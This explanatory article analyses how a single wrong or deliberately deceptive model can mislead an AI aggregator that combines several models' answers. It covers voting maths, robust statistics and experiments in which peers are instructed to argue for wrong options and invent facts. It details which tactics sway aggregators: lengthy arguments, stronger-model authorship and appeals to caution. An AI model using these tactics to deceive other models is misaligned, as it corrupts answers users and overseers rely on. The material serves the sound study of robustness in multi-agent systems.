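# How one wrong model can mislead an AI that combines answers from several models

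## What an aggregating model does and where it can fail

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give different answers to the same question, and a single model may answer differently on two separate runs. Developers take advantage of this by asking several models and combining their answers. The simplest way is to choose the most common one. Another is to give all the answers to another model, the *aggregator*, which reads them and writes the final answer. The models whose answers it reads are *peers*, and a set of peers working on the same question is a *panel*.

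Unlike a vote count, an aggregator can merge two half-right answers, side with a lone dissenter that has the better argument, and handle long reports, where there is nothing to count. But because it doesn't have to follow the majority, it can also adopt the mistake of one *faulty peer* (a peer that gives a wrong answer for any reason, including honest error) when all the others were right. A *deceptive peer* is a faulty peer that is acting on instructions to argue for a wrong answer.

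### One question, three arrangements

Suppose five models are given a forty-page lease and asked who pays for a burst pipe: (A) the landlord, (B) the tenant, (C) the insurer or (D) the water company. Under the lease, the landlord pays, so A is correct. Four of the models answer A. The fifth misreads an amendment about a different flat and answers B, with a confident paragraph that cites the amendment by number.

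Under a *majority vote*, each model gets the lease and the question but doesn't see the others' work. Ordinary code then collects the five letters and returns the most common one, which here is A, by four to one. The fifth model's paragraph has no effect because nothing reads it. This is a form of *independent judgement*, in which each model answers without seeing the others' answers and a fixed rule combines the results. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes alternatives to a plain count. A weighted rule gives each model a reliability weight and picks the answer with the most total weight. A similarity rule picks the response closest in meaning to all the others.

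The five models answer as before, and then another model, the aggregator, receives the question and their five answers. What else it receives varies considerably between systems. In one setup from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the peers return only a final answer, and the aggregator has instructions to pick the best candidate, or the closest one if all are wrong. That aggregator has no more information about its peers than the vote-counting code does. A setup in *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) also gives the aggregator each peer's reasoning and asks it to reason to its own answer.

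Aggregators also differ in *evidence access*, meaning whether they can open the original source or have only the peers' reports of it. An aggregator with access to the lease could look up the amendment and find that it concerns another flat. Without the lease, an aggregator has only four answers on one side and, on the other, one answer that cites a clause number.

Neither set of instructions requires the aggregator to follow the majority. It may write A, or it may write B because it finds the fifth answer the most specific. An aggregator's *overturn rate* is how often it gives a wrong answer when the majority of the panel is right. Its *rescue rate* is how often it gives the right answer when the majority is wrong. Both rates are zero for a majority vote, since it always gives the majority's answer.

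An *orchestrator* is an aggregator that also decides which models to ask and what to ask them. It starts with the question and a plan. For the lease, it might send one model to find the repairs clause, another to read the insurance schedule and a third to go through the amendments. A peer given such a task is a *sub-agent*. Each sub-agent sees its own assignment and any documents or tools that come with it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) points out that sub-agents generally cannot see the full task. Sub-agents send their findings back to the orchestrator, which either assigns more work or writes the answer.

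Suppose the sub-agent with the amendments makes the same misreading as before. This time no majority of four contradicts it, because the other sub-agents neither read the amendments nor answered the question of who pays. The orchestrator has one report that seems to settle the question and several that do not contradict it. Dividing the work saves effort but removes the duplicate answers that would have exposed the error.

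Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system of this type. A lead agent analyses the user's query and typically starts three to five sub-agents in parallel. Each has its own context window (the text a model can consider at one time), searches on its own, and condenses its findings for the lead agent. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. A final agent then matches the report's claims to sources. In the 2025 version, the sub-agents could not coordinate with one another, and the lead agent could not steer them while they ran.

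In such a system, problems can start with the lead agent's instructions, before any sub-agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's early lead agents gave short assignments such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains.

Researchers do not all use "independent" to describe voting systems. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares "centralized" systems, which have an orchestrator, with "independent" ones, whose agents do not communicate. The paper's independent system joins the agents' outputs end to end without comparing answers or counting votes, so its error rate is not that of a majority vote.

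### Mixture of Agents

Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known aggregating design, *Mixture of Agents* (MoA), in their June 2024 paper *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. They had noticed that models tended to write better responses when they could see other models' responses, even ones worse than they would have written alone. They reasoned that if one round of this helped, several might help more, so they stacked the models in layers. The models in each layer rewrite the answers from the layer before, and one last model writes the final answer.

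Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, state the rule compactly:

xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕(x₁, yᵢ)

Here x₁ is the user's question, yᵢ is the set of answers from layer i, and ⊕ means joining the texts, usually with some instructions added. Each layer after the first receives the original question plus the answers from the layer before it. Wolf and colleagues write an architecture as a row of numbers, one per layer. A 3-3-1 system has three models in the first layer, three in the second and one in the last. The lease panel with its single aggregator would be a 5-1.

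In a 3-3-1 system, the three first-layer models, which the MoA literature calls proposers, receive only the question. Each of the three second-layer models receives the question and all three proposals, and writes a new answer. The final aggregator receives the question and the three new answers, but not the original proposals. A mistake in one proposal therefore reaches all three second-layer models, and any of them may repeat it. If two do, the final aggregator receives two answers that agree, with no sign that both took the claim from the same proposal.

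Wang and colleagues instruct each aggregating model to synthesise the responses into one rather than just copy them, and warn it that some may be "biased or incorrect". This warning is the only protection against a bad peer in the basic design, which has no vote and no step that compares the final text with the responses that went into it. *Reasoning Consensus*, from July 2026, still uses a lightly adapted version of this instruction as a baseline.

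The original results are now dated, but they explain why the design spread. With six open models per layer and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the last aggregator, the system scored 65.1% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, where the previous best, GPT-4o, had scored 57.5%. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, a judge model compares the system's response with one from an older GPT-4 model. The score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. The benchmark therefore measures which response a judge model prefers, and a fluent answer containing a false claim can still win.

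In one side experiment, Wang and colleagues had the aggregator model select one of the proposed answers instead of writing a new one. Scores dropped clearly, which they take as a sign that the aggregator does more than choose among the answers. In another, they tested the same models as both proposers and aggregators. WizardLM scored 63.8% as a proposer but 52.9% as an aggregator, and LLaMA-3-70B scored 60.6% as a proposer and 45.0% as an aggregator. Supplying useful material and judging other models' material seem to be partly separate abilities, which matters if a developer chooses the aggregator by its solo performance.

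All of this assumes that the peer models are cooperative. Wolf and colleagues observed in 2025 that every existing implementation of MoA made this assumption. When they put a single deceptive model into a 3-3-1 system, the system's performance fell steeply.

### Model councils in commercial use

Companies now sell such arrangements under the name "council". Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, launched its Model Council in February 2026. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* explains that the user picks three models, which answer independently. A built-in synthesiser then compiles a table of where the answers agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. The user can also read each answer in full. At launch, only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use the feature.

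Microsoft announced a similar feature on 30 March 2026 for Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes how an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report on the same question. A separate judge model reads both reports and summarises their main findings, their disagreements and what each contributes that the other doesn't. According to Microsoft's support page, the user keeps both full reports, and the feature is available only to customers in an early-access programme.

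Unlike a plain MoA, both products let readers see the peers' answers, so a reader who doubts the summary can check it against the originals. How much this protects readers depends on whether they check, and the selling point of a council is that they don't have to read everything themselves. Microsoft's version has only two reports, so there is no majority when they conflict, and the reader's first impression of the conflict comes from the judge model.

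The same announcement introduced Critique, which is the default when the user leaves the choice of model on automatic. One model researches and drafts the report, and a second reviews the draft and produces the final version. A single model therefore again determines the final text, even though Critique doesn't use a panel.

### Two meanings of "single point of failure"

In engineering, a "single point of failure" is a component whose breakdown alone brings down the whole system. For a panel of models with an aggregator, the phrase can mean two things.

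The aggregator itself can make an error that nothing downstream corrects, since its text goes straight to the user. All five peers could answer A on the lease question, and the aggregator could still write B because it mixed up the options or lost track of a long input. An orchestrator has more ways to fail like this because it also plans. Reid and colleagues warn that an orchestrator's limitations can become bottlenecks for the whole system, because if it splits the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, every sub-agent's work suffers, even if the sub-agents are competent.

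The phrase can also mean that one peer errs and the aggregator passes the error on. In an example from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), the aggregator and four of its five peers were Qwen2.5 7B, a small model. Those four peers answered correctly. The fifth, the larger Qwen2.5 14B, was instructed to mislead, and the aggregator followed it. This is a single case with small models from 2024, so it shows only that an aggregator can be misled this way.

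A faulty model on a panel of five supplies only one of the five answers. It can override four correct answers only if the aggregator is able to disregard them and no later step corrects the result. Vote-counting code is also a single point of failure, since a bug in it would spoil every result, but the wording of one answer can't make it disregard the other four. An aggregating model has discretion over what to write, and its output is final, so a faulty answer that sways it can determine the result.

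Every error that an aggregator passes on is therefore also a failure of the aggregator, though it can also fail when no peer has made an error. This makes it hard to assign blame. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) labelled 220 failed runs of three agent systems and needed a rule to decide which agent was responsible. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check for such errors, they blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until that point. Even with this rule, their annotators did not always agree. Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

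Statistics on who causes failures have this problem too. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of four systems by hand, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the orchestrator. They attributed 67.7% of the failures to the orchestrator and 32.3% to the sub-agents. The 67.7% probably includes both failures the orchestrator caused unaided and failures where it mishandled a sub-agent's mistake. The orchestrator's share was highest, at 79.0%, in a document-retrieval system where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports from its sub-agents, and at least some of those failures may have begun with a bad report. Zhu and colleagues also found that the orchestrator could absorb some of its sub-agents' errors, and they think this extra load partly explains why it appears to fail more often. To separate the two kinds of failure, a researcher has to decide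 beforehand which sub-agent will be wrong, then compare the final answers with and without that sub-agent.

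## How much one bad answer can change a vote, an average or a model's synthesis

Because a majority vote follows a fixed rule, we can calculate a panel's accuracy with and without one bad model, and no experiment is needed. The same calculation gives a baseline for judging an aggregator, since a developer who uses an aggregator does so in place of the vote.

### Majority votes

The arithmetic of majority voting goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The voters are independent, so learning that one was right doesn't change the probability that the others were. Under these assumptions, a larger group (of odd size, to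 avoid ties) is more likely to reach the right answer by majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

Take five peers that are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 32.77%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 40.96%
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 20.48%

If five models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If one of the five is instead always wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 81.9% of the time. That one model lowers the vote's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, leaving it slightly better than a single good model.

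The fifth peer's vote matters only when the other four split two against two, which happens 6 × 0.8² × 0.2² = 15.4% of the time. On those questions, a good fifth peer is right 80% of the time and the bad one never is, so the bad peer lowers the vote's accuracy by 80% of 15.4%, or 12.3 points. On all other questions, neither the fifth peer's answer nor how well it argues affects the result.

Keeping models from seeing each other's answers doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, because something can still mislead them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence and shared concepts among the usual causes of shared errors. In the lease example, one badly worded amendment could mislead all five models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that panels of judge models fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the level expected from independent votes,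 so the 94.2% is probably too high for real models.

### Adding an aggregator

Let V be the accuracy of the majority vote, s the aggregator's overturn rate and r its rescue rate. The aggregator is right if the majority is right and it doesn't overturn it, or if the majority is wrong and it rescues the answer. Its accuracy is therefore

(1 − s)V + r(1 − V)

Suppose first that the aggregator never corrects a wrong majority, so r = 0. With one bad peer in five, the majority is right with probability V = 0.8192. The aggregator's accuracy drops to 80%, the same as a single good model's, when 1 − s = 0.8/0.8192, or s = 2.3%. If the aggregator overturns more than about one correct majority in 43, the user would do better asking a single good model.

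The threshold is higher for a larger panel. If one of nine peers is always wrong, at least five of the eight good ones must be right for a majority to be correct, which happens 94.4% of the time. The threshold is then 1 − 0.8/0.944, or about 15%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, which assumes that each good peer is right 80% of the time and that r is zero.

| Peers | Vote, all good | Vote, one always wrong | Overturn rate at which the aggregator only matches one good model |
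|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% | none: the vote is already worse |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90.1% | 11.2% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% | 15.2% |

Setting r to zero is pessimistic, since aggregators sometimes adopt a minority's correct answer. If the five-peer panel's aggregator correctly answered half of the questions that the majority got wrong, it could overturn up to 13.4% of correct majorities before its accuracy fell to that of a single good model.

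Beating the vote is harder than beating a single model. Suppose the vote is right in a share V of cases, and the aggregator corrects a share r of the vote's wrong answers but overturns a share s of its right ones. The aggregator then gains r(1 − V) and loses sV, so it beats the vote only if r is more than V/(1 − V) times s. With one bad peer in five, r has to be at least 4.5 times s. With one in nine, it has to be almost 17 times s, because the vote leaves so few wrong answers to correct.

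The formula uses a single overturn rate for every question, but an aggregator may well treat a narrow majority differently from a wide one. In the five-peer panel with one bad member, half of the correct majorities are 4–1 and half are 3–2. If an aggregator overturned only the 3–2 majorities, the highest tolerable overturn rate for them would be 4.7% instead of 2.3%.

An aggregator with some reason to doubt the majority risks much less by going against it when the vote is 3–2 than when it is 4–1. If all five peers are good, then by Bayes' rule the majority is right only 80% of the time in a 3–2 vote, compared with 98.5% in a 4–1 vote.

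*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rules whose only input is the models' answers, assuming that those answers are independent given the correct answer. It proves that no such rule beats a majority vote if the models are equally accurate. If their accuracies differ, the best rule gives each model a weight of ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)), where x is the model's accuracy and K is the number of options, and picks the option with the most total weight. Under that rule, a lone dissenter overrules the other models only if its weight exceeds their combined weight.

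By this formula, a fifth peer should override four agreeing peers of 80% accuracy on a two-option question only if it is right at least 99.6% of the time. With four options, as in the lease example, the figure rises to 99.99%, because four models are less likely to agree on the same wrong option by chance. Few peers are that reliable, so an aggregator that sides with a lone dissenter needs evidence from the reasoning or the source, beyond the answers themselves.

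The two-option model also exaggerates the harm from one bad vote in some cases. With four options, honest mistakes may be spread across the wrong answers, and the right answer can then win with only two votes out of five. A bigger omission is that the model doesn't account for how s depends on what the bad peer writes. The same aggregator could have a low overturn rate against a clumsy mistake and a high one against a skilful argument. When an orchestrator gives every sub-agent a different task, there is no majority, so s and r have no meaning.

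### Averages, medians and breakdown points

When the answers are numbers, a fixed rule usually takes some kind of average. Suppose the five models' estimates of the cost of repairing the pipe are £900, £950, £1,000, £1,050 and £1,100. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both £1,000. If the £900 estimate were £100,000 instead, the mean would rise to £20,820, but the median would rise only to £1,050.

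Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*, which Hampel introduced in 1968 and Donoho and Huber later developed for finite samples. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines the finite version as the smallest share of the inputs that, if replaced, can move the output arbitrarily far. For the mean of five numbers it is 1/5, because one extreme number is enough, and this share shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. For the median of n numbers it is (n + 1)/2 rounded down, divided by n, which is 3/5 for a panel of five. Two models that answer £100,000 can't push the median repair cost above £1,100, but three can push it to £100,000.

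This guarantee protects only against extreme damage. Replacing the £900 estimate with a faulty £1,200 moves the median as far as replacing it with £100,000 would, and the error is much harder to notice.

In a majority vote, where the options have no distances between them, we can similarly count how many peers would have to switch to change the result. Changing a 5–0 result takes three switches, but a 3–2 result can change with one.

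*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves a more general result about averages, but for a different problem, in which many computers train one model together. Each computer, or worker, sends a list of numbers (a proposed adjustment to the model) to a central server, which combines the lists. A "Byzantine" worker may send anything. If the server uses a weighted sum with fixed, nonzero weights, a single Byzantine worker can make the output any list of numbers.

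The proof is that the bad worker can subtract what the others will contribute from the output it wants, divide by its own weight, and submit the result. In the repair example, the four honest estimates add up to £4,100. To make the mean £5,000, the fifth must be 5 × £5,000 − £4,100 = £20,900. A smaller weight doesn't protect the result, because the bad worker can submit a larger number. A weight of zero would, but the server would have to know which worker was bad.

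Blanchard and colleagues assume that bad workers have access to the aggregation rule and everyone else's submissions. A model without access to the other answers can't set the mean to an exact value, but it can still shift the mean arbitrarily far.

Picking one submission instead of averaging them helps only partly. One rule, a numerical version of the similarity rule for text, picks the submission with the smallest total squared distance to the others. Two bad workers can defeat this rule if one submits a value so extreme that it moves the average of all the submissions far from the honest ones, and the other submits that average, which the rule then picks. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum that compares each submission only with its nearest neighbours. Their guarantee that Krum withstands f bad workers requires more than 2f + 2 workers in total, so withstanding one bad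 worker requires at least five workers.

One bad answer can do a lot of damage even when answers are limited to a fixed range. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one peer in five can move a plain mean by at most 0.2. But *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that some theorists recommend averaging log-odds instead (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), assuming that the forecasters are independent and well calibrated. Suppose four peers give 80% and a fifth gives 0.01%. The median is 80%, the plain mean is 64% and the log-odds average, converted back to a probability, is 32%. If the fifth gives exactly zero, the log-odds method also gives zero, whatever the other four answers are.

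An aggregating language model doesn't compute a weighted sum, so Blanchard and colleagues' result doesn't show that one peer can make it write anything. It may well dismiss £100,000 for a pipe repair as a typing error, which a mean can't do. But its answer, unlike the median, isn't guaranteed to stay within the range of the honest estimates. The model may also use a peer's reasons, which a median ignores, and these can change how much weight it gives to every answer. A £4,000 estimate with an explanation that the others left out the cost of opening up the wall might move the final estimate further than a £100,000 estimate with no explanation.

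A breakdown point describes what can happen in the worst case. The small Qwen aggregator that followed one deceptive peer against four correct ones shows that, for at least some aggregators, one bad peer in five is enough. The overturn rate describes how often this happens on average over many questions, and only experiments can measure it.

Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the central server works correctly. They note in a footnote that the server is a single point of failure, and that engineers can deal with this by running copies of it. Copies would help less with an aggregating model, because a misleading argument that changes one copy's answer could well change the others' too.

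### When one member's influence stays large

Adding more peers might reduce the effect of one bad answer, because each peer then makes up a smaller part of the panel. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when this works for people who learn from each other by averaging.

In their model, everyone starts with an independent estimate of the same quantity. The estimates are noisy but correct on average. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they pay attention to, and the weights never change. Under mild conditions on the network, everyone ends up with the same number, which is

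w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the starting estimates, and the w's, which add up to 1, measure each person's influence. A person has a lot of influence if other influential people trust them.

In the short version of their paper, Jackson and Golub call a growing network "wise" if the final estimates converge on the truth as more people join. They prove that this happens if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. Anyone whose influence doesn't shrink passes on a fixed share of their own error, however many others there are. A small group that everyone listens to, directly or through others, causes the same problem.

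Suppose one person exchanges estimates with everybody, the others exchange estimates only with that person, and everyone gives equal weight to their own estimate and to each one they hear. The central person's influence is then about a third, whether the network has a hundred people or a million.

Suppose 100 models have independent errors that are equally large on average. If one model has 30% of the influence and the others share the rest equally, the result is only about as accurate as a plain average of 10 or 11 models. If that model keeps its 30%, adding more models never makes the result more accurate than a plain average of about 11. These figures apply to honest errors, which are as likely to be high as low. If the influential model deliberately answers £10,000 too high, it raises the final estimate by £3,000, however many other models there are.

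Mixture of Agents somewhat resembles this model because it uses repeated rounds of rewriting. But a language model doesn't average with fixed weights, and Golub and Jackson's condition describes what happens as a network grows without limit. Real panels often have only three to six members, so we can't use the condition to predict how accurate a particular panel will be.

The rate at which an aggregator overturns correct votes, s, helps explain why adding peers may not fix a panel. If the vote is right with probability V and the aggregator corrects wrong votes at rate r, its accuracy is (1 − s)V + r(1 − V). As more good, independent peers join, V approaches 1 and the aggregator's accuracy approaches 1 − s. If one persuasive peer can keep s at 10%, accuracy levels off at 90%. If it can keep s above 20%, even a very large panel ends up worse than a single model that is right 80% of the time.

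### Measured gains from combining estimates

Brenne and Meske (2026) measured how much combining numbers helps with recent models in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*. They gave eight estimation problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 960 prompts. Five of the problems were rough-calculation puzzles, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway from scratch or the number of units of blood donated in a day. The other three used anonymised company data, for example asking for a 2024 share price given the prices from 2010 to 2023. The models returned only an estimate and a range, and none saw another's answer. For the mixed panel, Brenne and Meske averaged 30 answers, ten from each model.

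The average had a smaller percentage error than the typical individual answer on all eight problems, by 0.66 to 37.41 percentage points. The largest reduction was on the subway question, where the error fell from 109.52% to 72.11%. Claude's estimates there were mostly too low and the other two models' were mostly too high, so their errors partly cancelled.

Averaging could not have increased the error on this measure, because the error of a mean can't exceed the average error of the numbers in it. The two are equal when the numbers are all too high or all too low. This seems to have happened with Claude's thirty estimates of one share price, where the error was 22.55% both before and after averaging. The size of the reductions is therefore more informative than the fact that there were eight of them.

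Averaging answers from different models didn't always beat averaging repeated answers from one model. The mixed average had the lowest error on three problems, the average of thirty Claude answers on two others, and the average of thirty Gemini answers on another three. A user who doesn't know in advance which model will do well on a question may still prefer the mixture.

Brenne and Meske didn't include a deliberately faulty peer, but their results contain something similar. The mean of Gemini's thirty subway estimates was more than twice their median, which suggests that a few enormous figures pulled it up. Based on the medians they report for the mixed panels, using the median instead of the mean would have cut the error from 72% to about 11% on the subway question, from 42% to 17% on the amount of petrol a car uses in its lifetime, and from 16% to 2% on blood donations. The median was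 closer to the truth on five of the eight problems, and the mean was closer on the other three, by at most about five percentage points.

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues also found in *Wisdom of the Machines* (2026) that the median was more robust than the mean. They used three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 11B, to estimate the weights of people and small objects, and the prices of products, from photographs. The median of the three models' answers beat 68% of individual guesses on average. The median of three guesses is the middle one, so one wild estimate can't move it outside the range of the other two.

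If a developer has past questions with known answers, a weighted rule can do better than the mean or the median. Douven collected probability estimates from 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 questions from a prediction market. He used 160 older questions to fit the weights with logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and tested the result on 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended. The weighted rule beat the mean, the median and every individual model. A small neural network did about equally well, so the gain seems to come from the weights rather than from a more complex way of combining the estimates.

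Learned weights are only as reliable as the past results used to fit them. Douven found that the apparent advantage of the large commercial models over the small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on the newer questions, which suggests that much of the large models' earlier success came from having the outcomes in their training data. A peer can also get a high weight based on past questions and become faulty later. It would keep that weight until someone refitted the rule.

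## Why an aggregating model follows a wrong peer

An aggregator reads each peer's whole response, so two wrong answers that would count the same in a vote can affect it very differently. Researchers have tested five main influences: the number of wrong peers, how expert the wrong peer seems, the length and style of its argument, its position in the prompt, and whether it belongs to the same model family as the aggregator.

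A peer's reasoning can change a model's answer when the peer's answer alone doesn't. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) describes debates among five models over MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. In 487 cases, a model kept its answer when it reconsidered the question by itself and when it saw only the other models' answers, but switched to a peer's answer when it also saw the reasoning.

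*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) concludes that a message's influence depends on who the model thinks wrote it as well as on what it argues. The researchers showed models their peers' full messages, only the final answers, or only the reasoning. They also swapped the labels that told a model which text was its own.

### The number of wrong peers

The most detailed evidence on aggregators comes from *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, an April 2026 paper by Ko, Shin and colleagues, who call the aggregator a "representative agent". In each run, five peers answered a question and gave a one-sentence reason. Zero to five of them were deceptive, meaning they were told to argue for a particular wrong option and were allowed to invent facts and authorities. The aggregator received the question and all five responses in random order,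 and returned only an answer.

The questions came from three benchmarks:

- BBQ, which tests for social bias with short stories about two people. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't settle the question, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other version, the story contains the answer. Ko and colleagues used 6,276 questions about gender and race.
- MMLU-Pro, from which they took 1,400 questions with ten options each.
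- MetaTool, with 1,040 questions about whether a request needs an external tool and 995 about which of ten tools fits it.

The experiments used six models, all now old: Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first experiment, the aggregator and all five peers used the same model. This table gives the aggregator's accuracy on the BBQ gender questions where the story contains the answer.

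| Model | No deceptive peers | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.3% | 77.2% | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 83.4% | 81.4% | 65.1% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.0% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.5% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.3% | 86.3% | 84.0% | 70.1% |

With one deceptive peer, Qwen2.5 7B lost about five percentage points and the other models lost two points or less. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy usually changed by about a point or less, sometimes upwards, and the largest drop was 2.8 points. The effect was bigger when models had to decide whether a request needs a tool. Gemma lost 11.3 points, GPT-4o mini lost 5.4 points and Claude lost 4.6 points. A single confident peer may have had more influence on this task because the model has to judge its own abilities and the prompt doesn't contain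 enough information to determine the answer.

Qwen2.5 14B lost another 16 points when a second peer was deceptive, although three of the five peers were still honest. Honest mistakes probably explain part of this drop, because with two deceptive peers, a single mistake by an honest peer leaves the right answer without a majority.

Most models' accuracy fell sharply when they had three deceptive peers, but a majority vote would have done much worse. It would have got every question wrong, because the three peers all argued for the same wrong option and would have won every vote. GPT-4o still got 66% of these questions right. Ko and colleagues didn't run a vote for comparison, so they report changes in accuracy, not overturn rates.

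The instructions may also have made the aggregators more deferential. The prompt told them to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain it, which kept most of these models from working through the question. Ko and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, o4-mini, with GPT-4o as the deceptive peers. One deceptive peer lowered its accuracy on the race questions by at most 0.2 points, but three lowered it from 99.0% to 66.8% on the ambiguous ones.

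*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that a small minority of wrong peers has little effect through numbers alone. Models in the study saw answers from seven peers, with the number of correct peers varied. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 7.1% of the time when no peer was correct, but only 0.2% of the time when five were. Models with at most 4 billion parameters were easier to mislead, but their rate also fell, from 27.8% with no correct peers to 3.5% with four.

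Unanimous peers seem to do more harm when they are wrong than good when they are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) compares models that started with the right answer and faced unanimously wrong peers with models in the reverse situation. The harmful effect was five times as large as the helpful one, measured by odds ratios. This may be because the peers gave no reasons. Disagreement is enough to raise doubt about a correct answer, but a bare letter doesn't help a model solve a problem it got wrong. An aggregator that gives up a right answer to join a wrong panel has a lower rescue rate, and one that keeps a wrong answer against a correct panel has a higher overturn rate.

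### Apparent expertise

Ko and colleagues next changed which model served as the deceptive peer. The aggregator saw only labels such as "agent 3", so the writing was its only evidence of a peer's expertise.

With Qwen2.5 7B as the aggregator and no deceptive peer, accuracy on the BBQ questions was about 92.2%. One deceptive peer lowered it to 88.9% if that peer was also Qwen2.5 7B, to 87.2% if it was Qwen2.5 14B, and to 84.4% if it was GPT-4o. Replacing the deceptive Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o, a much stronger model, more than doubled the drop in accuracy, from 3.4 points to 7.8, even though either peer would have had only one vote in five if the models had voted on the answer.

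The larger Qwen2.5 14B was less sensitive to this change. Its accuracy was about 93.5% with no deceptive peer and between 91.3% and 93.1% with one, depending on which model wrote the peer's argument. When it chose among ten tools, a single deceptive peer made almost no difference, whichever model wrote the argument.

Ko and colleagues call this influence "perceived expertise", but the experiment can't separate the effect of a reputation for expertise from the effect of a better argument. A stronger model may give a more plausible reason for the wrong answer, and an aggregator that judges reasons on their merits would then follow that model more often.

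In one case from the paper, Qwen2.5 7B followed one deceptive Qwen2.5 14B against four correct peers. In the story, a neighbour supports a transgender man who has recently received a mental health diagnosis, and the question is who doesn't have such a diagnosis. The benchmark's answer is the neighbour. The aggregator chose "unknown" because, it explained, the story gives no information about the neighbour's mental health. That reading is defensible, and the aggregator didn't mention the peer's expertise. The case is therefore better evidence that a lone peer can persuade an aggregator with a reasonable-sounding objection than that the aggregator defers to expertise.

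*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that adding an explicit label of authority also made models more likely to change their answers, but that agreement among the peers had a larger effect.

### Length and style

The length experiment used one deceptive peer. The honest peers' arguments stayed at one sentence, while the deceptive peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. For Qwen2.5 14B on the BBQ questions where the story contains the answer, the deceptive argument grew from about 55 words to about 250.

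Adding paragraphs to the deceptive peer's argument lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9% on the gender questions and from 91.4% to 81.2% on the race questions. Adding a second deceptive peer with a one-sentence argument had lowered accuracy by 16 and 18 points, so the extra paragraphs had more than half the effect of another deceptive peer. For Qwen2.5 7B, the longer argument lowered accuracy by about three points, roughly the same as a second deceptive peer did.

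The effect was small elsewhere. On the ambiguous questions, Qwen2.5 14B lost almost nothing and Qwen2.5 7B lost about four points. On MMLU-Pro and the tool questions, neither model lost more than three points.

Ko and colleagues compare this to the way people can mistake talkativeness for competence. But three paragraphs can also hold more reasons than one sentence. The experiment varied length and room for reasons together, so it doesn't show whether padding alone would work, or whether the damage would shrink if the honest peers could write as much.

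In one example from the paper, set in a domestic violence crisis centre, a man has just started getting counselling, and a woman, an experienced therapist, "was able to help". The question is who provides counselling. The deceptive peer argued in five sentences that the story doesn't say who does. The aggregator acknowledged that several agents had chosen the woman, but agreed with the deceptive peer because the story never explicitly says that she counsels anyone.

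In this example and the one about the neighbour, the deceptive peer argued for caution. Caution may be an especially easy wrong answer to defend, since any short story leaves something unsaid. This could also explain why long arguments did so much more damage to Qwen2.5 14B when the story contained the answer. When the story didn't, caution was correct, and the deceptive peer had to accuse a particular person without evidence.

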